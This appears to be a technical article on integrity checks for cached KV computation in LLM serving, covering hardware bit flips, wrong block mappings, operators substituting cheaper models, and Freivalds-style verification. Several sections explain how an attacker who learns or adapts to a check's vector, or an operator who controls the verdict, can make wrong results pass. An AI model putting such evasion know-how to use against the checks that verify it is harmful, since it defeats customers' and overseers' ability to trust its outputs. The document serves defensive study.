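# Integrity checks on cached computation in LLM serving: random faults, limited attackers and untrusted operators

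## What a serving system caches and what can go wrong with it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Companies run LLMs on servers with graphics processors (GPUs), and each server usually answers many people at once. To avoid repeating the same arithmetic, the server keeps intermediate results in GPU memory and reuses them, both within a single answer and across different people's requests. An integrity check on this cached computation tests whether a reused result is the correct one. A hardware fault, an attacker or the company running the servers can each make the result wrong, and a check that works well against one of these may be useless against another.

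### Keys, values and why servers store them

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a list of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The server picks one, adds it to the end of the list and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

The part of the model that relates tokens to one another is attention. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, set out the arithmetic. At each layer of the model a token has a list of numbers, xᵢ. The layer multiplies xᵢ by three fixed matrices to get three new lists: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then multiplies the query of token i with the key of every token up to and including i, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

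aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₜ≤ᵢ exp(qᵢ·kₜ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ≤ᵢ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of the lists and oᵢ is the output for token i. Both sums stop at i, so adding a token at the end doesn't change the earlier keys and values, and the server can store them in the KV cache. For each new token, the server then computes one new query, key and value per layer. To produce the 500th token without the cache, it would have to run the model over the previous 499 again.

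From the second layer on, a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, because xᵢ already contains information from them. A server can therefore reuse stored keys and values only when the entire preceding text is the same.

The cache is also large. For the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B, Kwon and colleagues put it at 800 KB per token (two lists of 5,120 numbers in each of 40 layers, at two bytes per number), or up to 1.6 GB for one request of 2,048 tokens. Much of the engineering around the cache and a good share of the bugs come from trying to fit as many requests as possible into memory.

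### One request from prompt to answer

Suppose a shop runs an assistant whose instructions, called the system prompt, are 100 tokens long. Customer A asks a 20-token question, so the model's input is 120 tokens long.

During prefill, the engine (the software that runs the model) processes all 120 tokens in one parallel pass, which produces their keys and values and the probabilities for the first token of the answer. During decoding, each pass processes only the newest token and reads the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache. Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM* that calculation speed usually limits prefill and memory speed limits decoding, since every decoding pass must load all the model's weights and the cached values to produce one token.

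vLLM, the open-source engine that Kwon and colleagues built, divides the cache into KV blocks, each holding the keys and values for 16 tokens by default. Customer A's 120 tokens need eight blocks, the last of them half empty. The blocks can lie anywhere in the cache memory, so the engine keeps a block table with a row for each request, listing the physical blocks in reading order. Customer A's row might read 7, 1, 3, 9, 4, 15, 2, 8. The GPU fetches whatever blocks the row lists. During decoding, the first eight new tokens fill the last block. For the ninth token, the engine takes another block from its pool and adds that block's number to the row.

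Customer B now sends a different request with the same first 100 tokens as before. Prefix caching avoids recomputing most of them by using a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 also makes it practically impossible to find two different inputs with the same output. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the engine computes each full block's hash from the previous block's hash, the tokens in the block and any extra data needed to keep requests apart. This extra data can be a "salt", a value that a group of users can include so that only they share blocks. Because each hash depends on the previous one, the sixth block can match only if the first five do.

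For customer B, six blocks match, covering 96 tokens. The seventh block from A's request contains the last four tokens of the system prompt and the first 12 of A's question, so it would match only if B's question opened with the same 12 tokens. It doesn't, so the engine recomputes the four leftover tokens along with B's question. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, had almost the same layout in their experiments. Their system prompt of about 103 tokens gave six reliably shared blocks and a boundary block that they left out. The number of leftover tokens depends on the block size. In SGLang, another open-source engine, a block size of 64 would leave 36 of the shop's 100 tokens unshared, while a block size of 1 allows reuse token by token.

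In Qwen3-8B, the main model Yamamoto and Matsuura tested, a block takes up about 2.25 MiB across all layers, so the six shared blocks take up about 13.5 MiB. Every later customer reads the same physical copy of these blocks. The engine keeps a block while any request is using it. After that, it discards the least recently used blocks first when it needs space, so a popular system prompt, along with any error in its blocks, can stay in memory indefinitely.

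The lookup hash does not protect against this because it covers only the tokens, not the keys and values that the engine stored for them. If the stored keys or values change later, customer B's tokens still match and the engine returns the damaged block.

### Three properties under one word

"Integrity" can mean at least three things here: the stored bytes are unchanged, the request reads the blocks that belong to it, and the stated model computed the values correctly. Each can fail while the other two hold.

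First, the cached bytes can change if a fault in GPU memory flips one bit in the third shared block after the engine has written it. The model's arithmetic was correct and customer B's row in the block table lists the right block, but one number in the block is now different. Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated such flips in vLLM, and most of the answers that changed were still fluent text.

A request can also read the wrong block. If B's row has a 12 where it should have a 3, B's answer draws on somebody else's text, even though block 12 is undamaged and its contents are correct for the request that produced them. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 29 past KV cache bugs from the patch histories of vLLM and SGLang and classed six of them as wrong block mappings. These bugs seldom cause a crash, because the wrong address still lies inside the one large region of memory that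 the engine reserved for the cache. Hardware faults can have the same effect. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single corrupted table entry can make one customer's request read another customer's blocks while the cached values stay unchanged.

Correct computation fails if, for example, the operator advertises a model with 16-bit weights but runs a version rounded to 4 bits, which needs less memory. The stored bytes are unaltered and every request reads its own blocks, but the cached values come from a different model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) treats undeclared rounding, wrong weights and wrong settings for picking tokens as failures of this kind. It cites an evaluation of companies serving Kimi K2, in which some reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation on coarse measures of how the model called software tools. The scores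 don't distinguish cheating from honest mistakes, and a customer would also have trouble telling them apart.

Real faults can be harder to classify than these examples. In one vLLM bug that Cheong and colleagues reproduced, the engine moved a request's writing position back into a shared block that the request was only supposed to read. The request then overwrote the keys and values of one token, and every later request with that prefix read the changed values. The engine used the wrong block for the write, but this corrupted the bytes in a block that was the correct one for later requests to read.

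It is still useful to distinguish these properties, because checking them requires different evidence. A checksum (a short value computed from the data, for later comparison) can reveal the flipped bit in block 3. It will match when B reads block 12 by mistake, since nothing in block 12 has changed. It will also match, for as long as the block exists, if the engine computed it from the 4-bit model's output.

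### Why healthy GPUs give different results

A program can test for exact equality to find out whether stored bytes have changed. Testing whether a computation was correct is harder, because two healthy GPUs running the same model on the same input may produce different numbers.

Computers store most of an LLM's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed count of significant digits and drops the rest. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with three decimal digits, where 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250 instead of the exact 1253.4. The order of the additions affects which digits are dropped. In double precision, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Every layer of an LLM adds up long series of products, and the GPU can split each sum among its cores in more than one way.

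The main cause of the differences is the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. GPU programs add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on traffic, so the last digits of customer A's result depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines rejects, for LLMs, the common explanation that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, because the same matrix multiplication on the same data, run repeatedly on one GPU, gave identical bits every time.

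Those digits usually don't matter, but when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer can then differ too. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With GPU programs that keep the order of addition fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These programs are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the better of two fixed-order versions took 42 seconds for a job that vLLM normally did in 26. The method also requires the same hardware and software on both sides, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that real deployments often mix several kinds of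 GPU and engine.

Using the cache can change the order of addition. vLLM's documentation says prefix caching won't change the model's outputs, which is true mathematically. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three models on school mathematics problems with and without a KV cache. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two versions produced different tokens in every pair of runs. In 32-bit arithmetic, the token differences disappeared. They wrote their own generation loop, so differences may well be less frequent in a production engine. Yamamoto and Matsuura saw no differences in 60 fault-free trials on vLLM, but they compared two runs that both read a filled cache, which is an easier test than comparing a cached run with an uncached one. A verifier that recomputes an answer without the cache should therefore expect small discrepancies even when nothing has gone wrong.

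### The parts of a check, and who holds them

Every check needs a reference value, a comparison, a verdict and a response. The defence that Yamamoto and Matsuura added to vLLM is a simple example. After the engine fills a shared block, it computes a SHA-256 checksum over the stored keys and values and keeps it with the block's records. This checksum is separate from the lookup hash, which covers tokens. On each later cache hit, the engine recomputes the checksum and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, it discards the block and recomputes it.

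Karvonen and colleagues instead check whether the operator ran the promised model. In their replay check, the verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the recorded prompt and answer, then scores how much the operator's tokens differ from what the trusted copy would have produced.

| Part | Checksum on a stored block (Yamamoto and Matsuura) | Replay check (Karvonen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
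| Reference value | Checksum from when the block was filled, on the serving machine | Fresh run of a trusted copy, on the verifier's machine |
| Comparison | Exact equality, by the engine | Score against a threshold, by the verifier |
| Verdict | The engine's | The verifier's |
| Response | The engine discards the block and recomputes it | Left to the verifier or the customer |

A check can raise a false alarm by rejecting a good result, or miss an error by accepting a wrong one. Checking that stored bytes are exactly equal involves little trade-off between the two. A replay check has to allow for rounding, so somebody must choose a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as noise. Lowering the tolerance reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues set theirs from runs they knew to be honest. When they pooled honest runs from two types of GPU, the range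 of normal scores for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, widened enough to make a small change in the randomness setting hard to detect.

The protection a check gives also depends on who controls each part of it. A checksum on the serving machine is enough to catch a stray bit flip, because a fault that damages a block will almost never also change the checksum to match. Someone who can write to both the block and its stored checksum can replace both, and the check will still pass. The operator controls all four parts of the vLLM check and could also switch it off.

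The reference value, at least, can be kept outside the operator's control, and it can be small. A Merkle tree condenses many pieces of data into one hash. To build one over 1,024 blocks, the operator hashes each block, hashes the results in pairs to get 512 new values, and repeats the pairing until a single value, the root, remains. With SHA-256 the root is 32 bytes long. An outsider who keeps only the root can later test any block. The operator hands over the block and the ten neighbouring hashes on its path to the top, 320 bytes in all, and the outsider recomputes the path and compares the result with the root. Keeping a copy of the blocks instead would take 2.25 GiB, at 2.25 MiB per block. Any later change to a block would lead to a different root, and the operator cannot alter the outsider's copy. But the check shows only that a block is the one the operator put into the tree, so blocks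 that came from the 4-bit model would all pass.

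## Three threat models, and one check tested under each

A threat model specifies what a source of error can change and, if the source is a person, what they know and can choose. What can be chosen matters most here. A random fault involves no choice, a limited attacker can choose the error, and an operator who controls the verifier can choose its verdict. A matrix multiplication small enough to do by hand shows how much a check's usefulness depends on these differences.

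### Checking a product without repeating it

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in an LLM, including the steps that produce keys and values. Suppose a GPU has to multiply these two matrices:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]  and  B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

The correct product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]], where the 19 comes from 1·5 + 2·7. To test it, the verifier multiplies both sides of AB = C by the vector (1, 1). Multiplying C by (1, 1) adds up each row, which gives (41, 93). On the other side, B times (1, 1) is (11, 15), and A times (11, 15) is also (41, 93). The two results must agree because C is correct and (AB)r = A(Br) for any vector r.

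The check saves work only with larger matrices. If each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million, for three matrix-vector products.

Checks of this kind go back to a 1984 scheme by Huang and Abraham, described in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017). *V-ABFT* (2026), a fault-detection method for low-precision arithmetic, still uses the vector of ones to detect errors.

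If the GPU returns 20 instead of 19, the first row adds up to 42 and the check fails. It also fails if any other single number changes, because that changes the sum of its row. But if the first row comes back as 20, 21, the sum is still 41 and the check passes.

### Who chooses the error

Let E be the returned matrix minus the correct one. If the first row returned is (20, 21), the first row of E is (1, −1) and the second is (0, 0). The check accepts exactly when Er = (0, 0).

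In the random-fault model, a physical process produces E without regard to the check. The miss rate is then an average over the errors that this process tends to produce:

miss rate = Pr over E [check accepts, given E ≠ 0]

A limited attacker picks E from a set of permitted changes. The attacker knows how the check works but can't alter the verifier or read its secret s, which in a matrix check is the vector. An average is no use here, because the attacker will pick whichever change works best. The miss probability has to be small for all of them:

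for every permitted E ≠ 0:  Pr over s [check accepts] ≤ ε

An operator who controls the verifier picks both E and the verdict:

for every E:  Pr [reported verdict is "accept"] = 1, whenever the operator wants it

These models describe a party's power over the check rather than its role, so an operator who runs the GPUs while the customer keeps the verifier is a limited attacker for this check. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) define integrity as requiring that, for any server and any input, the probability that the user accepts a wrong result stays below a stated bound. Their server can return any result, but the verifier runs in a protected part of the processor that the server can't read.

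The vector (1, 1) is fixed and public, so for any given E the check either always accepts or always rejects. It catches every change to a single number, even if the attacker knows everything about the check, but an attacker who can change two numbers in the same row can add (1, −1), which always passes.

Adding more public checks catches more tampering, but not all of it. Column sums would catch the row 20, 21, because the columns should add up to 62 and 72 but now add up to 63 and 71. An attacker who also changes the second row to 42, 51 restores both column sums. *V-ABFT* adds a second vector that weights each number by its position, which helps to locate an error. With weights 1, 2, 3, an attacker can add 1, −2 and 1 to three neighbouring numbers without changing the plain sum or the weighted sum. Ji and colleagues point out that ruling out every such pattern would take as many independent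 constraints as the matrix has entries, which amounts to checking every entry.

*Pseudorandom Data and Universal Hashing*, lecture notes by Roughgarden (2014), gives the general reason. A fixed function that maps many inputs to fewer outputs must give some different inputs the same output, so any guarantee needs randomness in either the data or the function. A randomly drawn vector can be likely to catch any given error, but no single vector catches every error, because any vector (r₁, r₂) misses the row error (r₂, −r₁).

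### What an average over random faults can hide

A miss rate for random faults is accurate only if the assumed distribution of faults is. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, flipped bits in the results of 4,096-by-4,096 matrix multiplications, then checked them with the vector of ones, allowing for rounding error. The results were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set a number's scale and seven mantissa bits that set its digits. The check caught 76% of single flips in the exponent, 78% in the sign, 5% in the upper four mantissa bits and none in the lowest three.

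With the same check and tolerance, these rates would average about 44% if all 16 bits were equally likely to flip, and 76% if faults struck only the exponent. Neither number describes real hardware, because Khosla injected the faults in software and changed only the finished product.

Random faults can also follow a pattern that a check always misses. Ji and colleagues note that faults in the circuits that select memory addresses commonly swap rows or columns. Swapping the columns of C gives [[22, 19], [50, 43]], whose row sums are still 41 and 93, so a row check misses the swap. Column sums would reveal it here, but in Ji and colleagues' own example both columns add up to 12, so the swap passes both checks.

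Studies of cached data sometimes mix the two kinds of figure. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's threat model, the attacker is another customer on the same GPU who deliberately flips bits through Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by rapidly activating neighbouring rows. In their experiment, however, software flipped a chosen bit position in a number picked uniformly at random from the shared blocks, so the resulting rates of changed answers are averages over those locations. An attacker who could also choose the number might do more damage than average. Their claim for the checksum is stronger because it covers every single-bit change.

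### A vector the attacker does not know

Suppose the verifier keeps the vector secret and uses (1, 3). B times (1, 3) is (23, 31), and A times that is (85, 193). The correct C times (1, 3) is also (85, 193). The altered row (20, 21) gives 20 + 63 = 83 instead of 85, so the check now detects the change it missed with (1, 1).

Someone who knows the vector can get around the check just as easily. The attacker only needs a row error whose product with (1, 3) is zero, such as (3, −1), since 3 × 1 + (−1) × 3 = 0. Adding that error changes the row to 22, 21, which still gives 22 + 63 = 85.

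| First row returned | Vector (1, 1): should give 41 | Vector (1, 3): should give 85 | Operator writes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19, 22 (correct) | 41, passes | 85, passes | Passes |
| 20, 22 | 42, caught | 86, caught | Passes |
| 20, 21 | 41, passes | 83, caught | Passes |
| 22, 21 | 43, caught | 85, passes | Passes |

An operator who controls the check's recorded result can return a matrix of zeros and record a pass, no matter which vector the program used or how many times it ran the check.

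### Freivalds' bound

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how likely a secret vector is to miss an error. The argument is simplest in a field of size p, where p is prime. The field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and after each calculation we keep only the remainder on division by p. With p = 101, for example, 60 + 50 gives 9. Dividing by any number except 0 has exactly one answer, and no rounding occurs.

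The verifier draws each component of r uniformly at random from the field. Suppose the returned product is wrong, so that E has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The check can accept only if row i of Er is zero:

Eᵢ₁r₁ + Eᵢ₂r₂ + … + Eᵢₙrₙ = 0

With every component of r except rⱼ fixed, the equation has exactly one solution for rⱼ, because Eᵢⱼ is nonzero and we can divide by it. The verifier draws that value with probability 1/p. Any other rows of E can only add conditions, so the check accepts a wrong product with probability at most 1/p. If the verifier runs the check with k independently drawn vectors, a wrong product passes every time with probability at most p⁻ᵏ.

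In the worked example with p = 101, there are 10,201 possible vectors. The row error (1, −1) passes the check only when r₁ = r₂, which holds for 101 of the vectors, or one in 101. The row error (3, −1) passes for a different set of 101. Repeating the check five times brings the chance of missing either error below one in ten billion.

Freivalds' original version used vectors of zeros and ones. Ji and colleagues explain that it misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2 per vector, so it takes 20 repetitions to get below one in a million. Tramèr and Boneh work in a field of size 2²⁴ − 3, where the chance of a miss with a single vector is at most about one in 17 million.

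The random vector is slightly worse than the public vector (1, 1), which always catches the simplest fault, a change from 19 to 20. The random vector misses that change if r₁ is 0, which has a chance of 1 in 101, or 1 in 2 with the original zeros and ones. A verifier who excludes zeros when drawing the vector will always catch it, and the bound rises only from 1/101 to 1/100.

Freivalds' check relies on a random vector, but a random error can give nearly the same protection. Suppose the verifier uses the public vector (1, 1), and a fault makes the error in the first row a random pair from the field, other than (0, 0). Of the 10,200 possible pairs, 100 cancel, so the check misses one in 102, almost the same rate as for a secret vector and a fixed error. However, the verifier can ensure that its own vector is random, but cannot ensure that the fault is.

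The bound doesn't establish whether the check is worth the computation it takes. In decoding, a request contributes one new token at a time, so the product is often a matrix times a single vector. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) note in *Maverick* that a direct Freivalds check then takes as much computation as the multiplication itself. One way to avoid this is to multiply the secret vector by the model's fixed weights once and reuse the result, as Tramèr and Boneh do. However, reusing a secret makes the bound's premises harder to satisfy.

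### When the error can depend on the vector

Freivalds' argument assumes that the product is fixed before the verifier draws the vector, that the vector is secret, and that the arithmetic is exact. The first two assumptions keep the error from depending on the vector or on anything the vector has influenced. The row 22, 21 passed because the attacker adapted it to the vector (1, 3).

If the verifier draws a fresh vector after the product has arrived, it can publish the vector immediately, since the server can no longer change its answer. If the vector exists before then, the verifier has to keep it secret. Merbaum and colleagues use a definition of soundness in which the adversary has unlimited computing power and sees all public parameters, but has to return its answer before the verification program makes its random choices. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) restricts Freivalds'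 bound to "a fixed incorrect product over a field".

A server can learn about a reused secret vector just from whether each check passes or fails. Suppose the verifier keeps (1, 3) and lets the server try again after each rejection. The server returns first rows with errors (0, −1), (1, −1), (2, −1) and (3, −1). The first three fail, each ruling out some possible vectors, and the fourth passes. Tramèr and Boneh show that n checks with the same secret vector raise the chance of accepting an error by at most a factor of n. This bound gives little protection when p = 101, but when p = 2²⁴ − 3, the chance after a thousand checks is still at most about one in 17,000.

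If the verifier also reveals by how much a check failed, the secret leaks much sooner. Changing 19 to 20 makes the two sides differ by r₁, which is 1. Changing 22 to 23 makes them differ by r₂, which is 3. Two deliberate failures reveal the whole vector, and n failures reveal a vector of length n.

A related problem arises with linear sketches, which use a fixed hidden matrix to compress a long vector into k numbers, from which a program estimates the vector's length. *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) proved that someone who chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers can force errors with a number of inputs polynomial in k. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) found that, at a fixed accuracy, a good sketch can handle only about k² of these adapted inputs, compared with exponentially many chosen in advance.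 The paper's attack works against every hidden matrix that compresses enough, even if the program giving the answers has unlimited computing power, is designed with knowledge of the attack, and changes its method after every question.

The attack also works when the program only has to tell short vectors from long ones. That is close to what a check with a tolerance does when it decides whether Er is small enough to be rounding noise. Neither paper deals with checking matrix products, so the k² figure shouldn't be applied directly to a serving system. Even there, a hidden projection that is safe against errors fixed in advance may fail much sooner once an attacker can see its answers.

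Drawing a fresh vector for every check avoids the problem. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses Freivalds' check as an example of a test whose error bound holds in each round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. It contrasts such bounds, which cover every strategy the tested party could use, with error rates averaged over a set of tasks.

The unknown quantity can also be the stored data. Karpovsky (2018), in *Robust Codes (Weak Attacks)*, measures an error by the share of valid stored words that it would turn into other valid words. In any linear code, such as a simple parity bit, some errors do this to every valid word, so they are never detected. A nonlinear code can do better. Suppose a system stores each number x together with x², in a field of size p. An error that adds a to the first and b to the second passes only if (x + a)² = x² + b.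 When a isn't zero, this holds for at most one value of x, so a fixed error goes undetected with probability at most 1/p if all values of x are equally likely. Someone who can read x can set b = 2ax + a², and the error always passes.

### What floating point changes

Floating-point arithmetic breaks only the third premise, since the timing of the draw and the secrecy of the vector don't depend on the number format. Because of rounding, the verifier has to accept differences between the two sides up to some tolerance. The counting argument then fails because a range of values for rⱼ will pass instead of only one.

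Ji and colleagues worked out a replacement. Their verifier draws the components of r from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In exact real arithmetic, such a vector would miss a wrong product with probability zero. With a tolerance, the probability depends on the size of the error. For the row error (1, −1), the two sides differ by r₁ − r₂, which has a standard deviation of about 1.41. If the tolerance is 0.1, the difference falls within it 5.6% of the time, and the chance that ten independent vectors all miss the error is less than one in a trillion.

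For the row error (0.01, −0.01), the standard deviation is 0.014 and the difference almost always stays within the tolerance. Testing ten more vectors barely improves detection. The attacker can evade the check without knowing the vector, by keeping the change small. The guarantee now covers only products that are wrong by clearly more than the tolerance, instead of every wrong product. Whether the smaller errors matter depends on how they affect the rest of the model's computation.

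The alternative is to restore exact arithmetic by converting the model's numbers to integers. Tramèr and Boneh did this for image-recognition networks and lost less than 0.5% in accuracy. Merbaum and colleagues did it for language models in a 31-bit field. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and by 0.2% for Llama 4. The field must be large enough to hold every correct value, and the verifier must reject entries outside the permitted range. Without the range check, a server could return 120 instead of 19 when p = 101, since both leave the same remainder when divided by 101.

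Conversion doesn't suit the attention step that turns query-key products into weights, because that step uses the exponential function, which produces floating-point numbers. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) leaves that step to the GPU and therefore uses the normally distributed vectors, with a tolerance, instead of a finite field.

### Where software bugs belong

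Unlike a random fault, a software bug may produce the same wrong result every time the program runs on the same input, so running it again won't reveal the bug. But the bug isn't designed to get past the check, as an attack would be. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites tests that ran 87,840 variants of machine learning models on five kinds of hardware. The testers found between one and 13 faulty operations on each platform, none of which raised an error.

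An average over random faults is a poor guide to bugs, because a bug that swaps two columns will do so every time and pass the row-sum check every time. Freivalds' bound is a better guide because it holds for every wrong product that doesn't depend on the vector, and a bug in the multiplication code normally has no access to the vector. For this check, a bug is therefore best treated as an error that a limited attacker chose in advance.

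That covers only bugs in the multiplication itself. Suppose the engine loads [[5, 6], [7, 9]] instead of B and multiplies it correctly, giving [[19, 24], [43, 54]]. If the verifier takes its copy of B from the same place, the check passes for every vector. Song, Cao and colleagues found a fault of this type in caches that several servers share (*Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, 2026). The lookup key left out which adapter (a small set of extra weights that specialises a model) had produced the stored keys and values. Ordinary requests then read values computed with another adapter, and accuracy in one test fell from 0.94 to 0.64, even though each stored value could be the correct result of its own multiplication.

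The verifier can have bugs too. While auditing the analysis code, Khosla found that its threshold comparison counted non-finite discrepancies as passes. Some exponent flips had produced these discrepancies, which were the most extreme failures, so the bug lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points.

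## Random bit flips in stored blocks

A checksum catches a single flipped bit in a shared block of the shop's system prompt. If the flip goes undetected, the harm depends on which bit flipped, how many requests read the block and what those requests are for.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

By default, vLLM stores the cache in the model's own number format, which for Qwen3-8B is bfloat16. The sign bit s, the eight exponent bits (read as a whole number e from 0 to 255) and the seven mantissa bits m together give the value

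x = (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × 1.m

where 1.m is a binary fraction between 1 and 2. The number 0.5 has s = 0, e = 126 and a mantissa of zeros.

Flipping the sign bit turns 0.5 into −0.5. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RangeGuard* that flipping one mantissa bit changes a number by at most half its size, and flipping all seven changes it by less than its full size. Exponent bits are more dangerous because they scale the number. Flipping the lowest one doubles or halves it, while flipping the highest multiplies or divides it by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A change from 0 to 1 multiplies the number, so the error can be larger than the number itself. That can't happen with a change from 1 to 0, which divides the number and so only moves it towards zero.

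The stored exponent of 0.5 is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the highest bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping any of the next six bits makes it smaller. The highest exponent bit is 0 for every number below 2 in absolute value, and the next three are 1 unless the number is tiny. For numbers from 2 up to about 131,000, these four bits are reversed, so flipping the highest makes the number almost zero and flipping any of the next three makes it at least 65,536 times larger.

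In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into several models and found that the models recovered less well in bfloat16 than in 8-bit integers, float16 or float32. They attribute this to bfloat16's large exponent field. Float16 has only five exponent bits, so the worst bit flip multiplies a number by 65,536.

### 2,400 flips in one system prompt

Yamamoto and Matsuura tested all 16 bit positions on Qwen3-8B. In each trial, vLLM answered a batch of requests that shared the system prompt, always taking the most probable token. They then flipped one bit in a randomly chosen number in the six shared blocks, and vLLM answered the same requests again, with up to 128 tokens per answer. They flipped bits only in stored values, not keys, because errors in values reach the output of attention directly. They ran 30 trials for each combination of bit position and batch size,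 using five batch sizes from 2 to 32, for a total of 2,400 trials, or 150 per bit position.

| Flipped bit | 0.5 would become | Requests with a changed answer | Trials that collapsed, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.504 | 19.8% | 0 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 | 42.7% | 0 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 45.0% | 0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 54.2% | 24 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 91.9% | 127 |
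| Sign bit | −0.5 | 45.9% | 0 |

A trial "collapsed" if every answer in the batch changed and the new text had almost nothing in common with the old, usually because the model repeated itself endlessly. At 13 of the 16 positions, less than 1% of trials collapsed, and the changed answers were fluent and on topic. For example, one answer to a request about displaying atoms used the example names "Hydrogen" and "Helium" before the flip and "Hydrogen" and "Oxygen" after it. A reader who had not seen the original would have no reason to suspect a fault.

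At the highest exponent bit, 23 of 150 trials did not collapse, and at each of the next two bits, 24 trials collapsed. These counts fit the arithmetic of the format if about one in six of the chosen numbers had an absolute value of 2 or more. That proportion is inferred from the counts, and the study did not measure it.

A flip changed about 45% of the answers, averaged over all positions. Batch size did not significantly affect this share, so larger batches contained more changed answers. Answers to requests with a different system prompt never changed in 120 further trials.

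To see whether the damage fades, Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped one bit and then sent 100 requests in sequence through the damaged block. They repeated this 240 times, using four bit positions and two models. The share of changed answers showed no significant trend in any condition. This is unsurprising, because the engine never rewrites a full block and each new request starts from the same damaged number. The block also stayed in the cache throughout every run, so the number of changed answers grew in proportion to the number of requests. For Qwen3-8B, the share of changed answers averaged 32% at the lowest mantissa bit and 91% at the highest exponent bit.

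### How often a changed answer is a wrong one

A fault may change an answer without making it worse. Huang and colleagues also put faults into the KV cache and scored three models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell by only 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points, and faults in keys lowered it about as much as faults in values.

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, a follow-up from November, measured the harm more directly. They took questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly without a fault, flipped a bit at each of 30 random locations in the shared blocks, and counted how many answers changed and how many became wrong. They tested the highest mantissa bit and the sign bit, neither of which had caused any collapses in the earlier study. The results for the mantissa bit were:

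| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming (MBPP+) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% (0–6.2%) |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% (4.6–7.6%) |
| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% (40–76%) |

Flipping the sign bit gave almost the same numbers. Much of the difference between the tasks is probably because a program can change in many ways and still pass its tests, while a trivia answer of a few words leaves little room for harmless changes. The share of changed answers is therefore a poor guide to harm, since flips changed about 25 times as many programming answers as trivia answers but made about the same fraction of answers wrong in both tasks.

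In a fourth task, the system prompt told the model to decline medical questions. The flip changed 17% of the refusals, but only 12 of 2,670 became violations, all on two questions. In these cases, the model began with the required refusal and then made a medical claim.

Most of the harm occurred on questions that were already difficult for the model. Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled 16 answers per question without any fault and called a question fragile if at least one answer was wrong. Fragile questions made up 11% of the trivia set and accounted for all 204 harmful cases. On MMLU-Pro, they made up half the set and accounted for 627 of 659 harmful cases. An operator can use the same sampling to estimate how vulnerable its own traffic is, if it can score the answers.

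Ordinary rounding differences also make some answers wrong. Changing only which requests the server processed together made 1.5% of the MMLU-Pro answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a bit flip. On programming tasks, this regrouping changed 11% of the answers, almost as many as a bit flip, but made none wrong.

Scoring choices also affect the figures. The automatic scorer for trivia rejected some acceptable wordings, and when the researchers read the answers, the harmful share of changes fell from 59% to 47%. On MMLU-Pro, nearly half of the harmed answers lacked the required closing tag, so a simple format check would have flagged them. The study started only from correct answers, so it didn't count wrong answers that a flip corrected. The ARC accuracy figures include changes in both directions, which may partly explain why they look milder.

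### Hashing a block again before reuse

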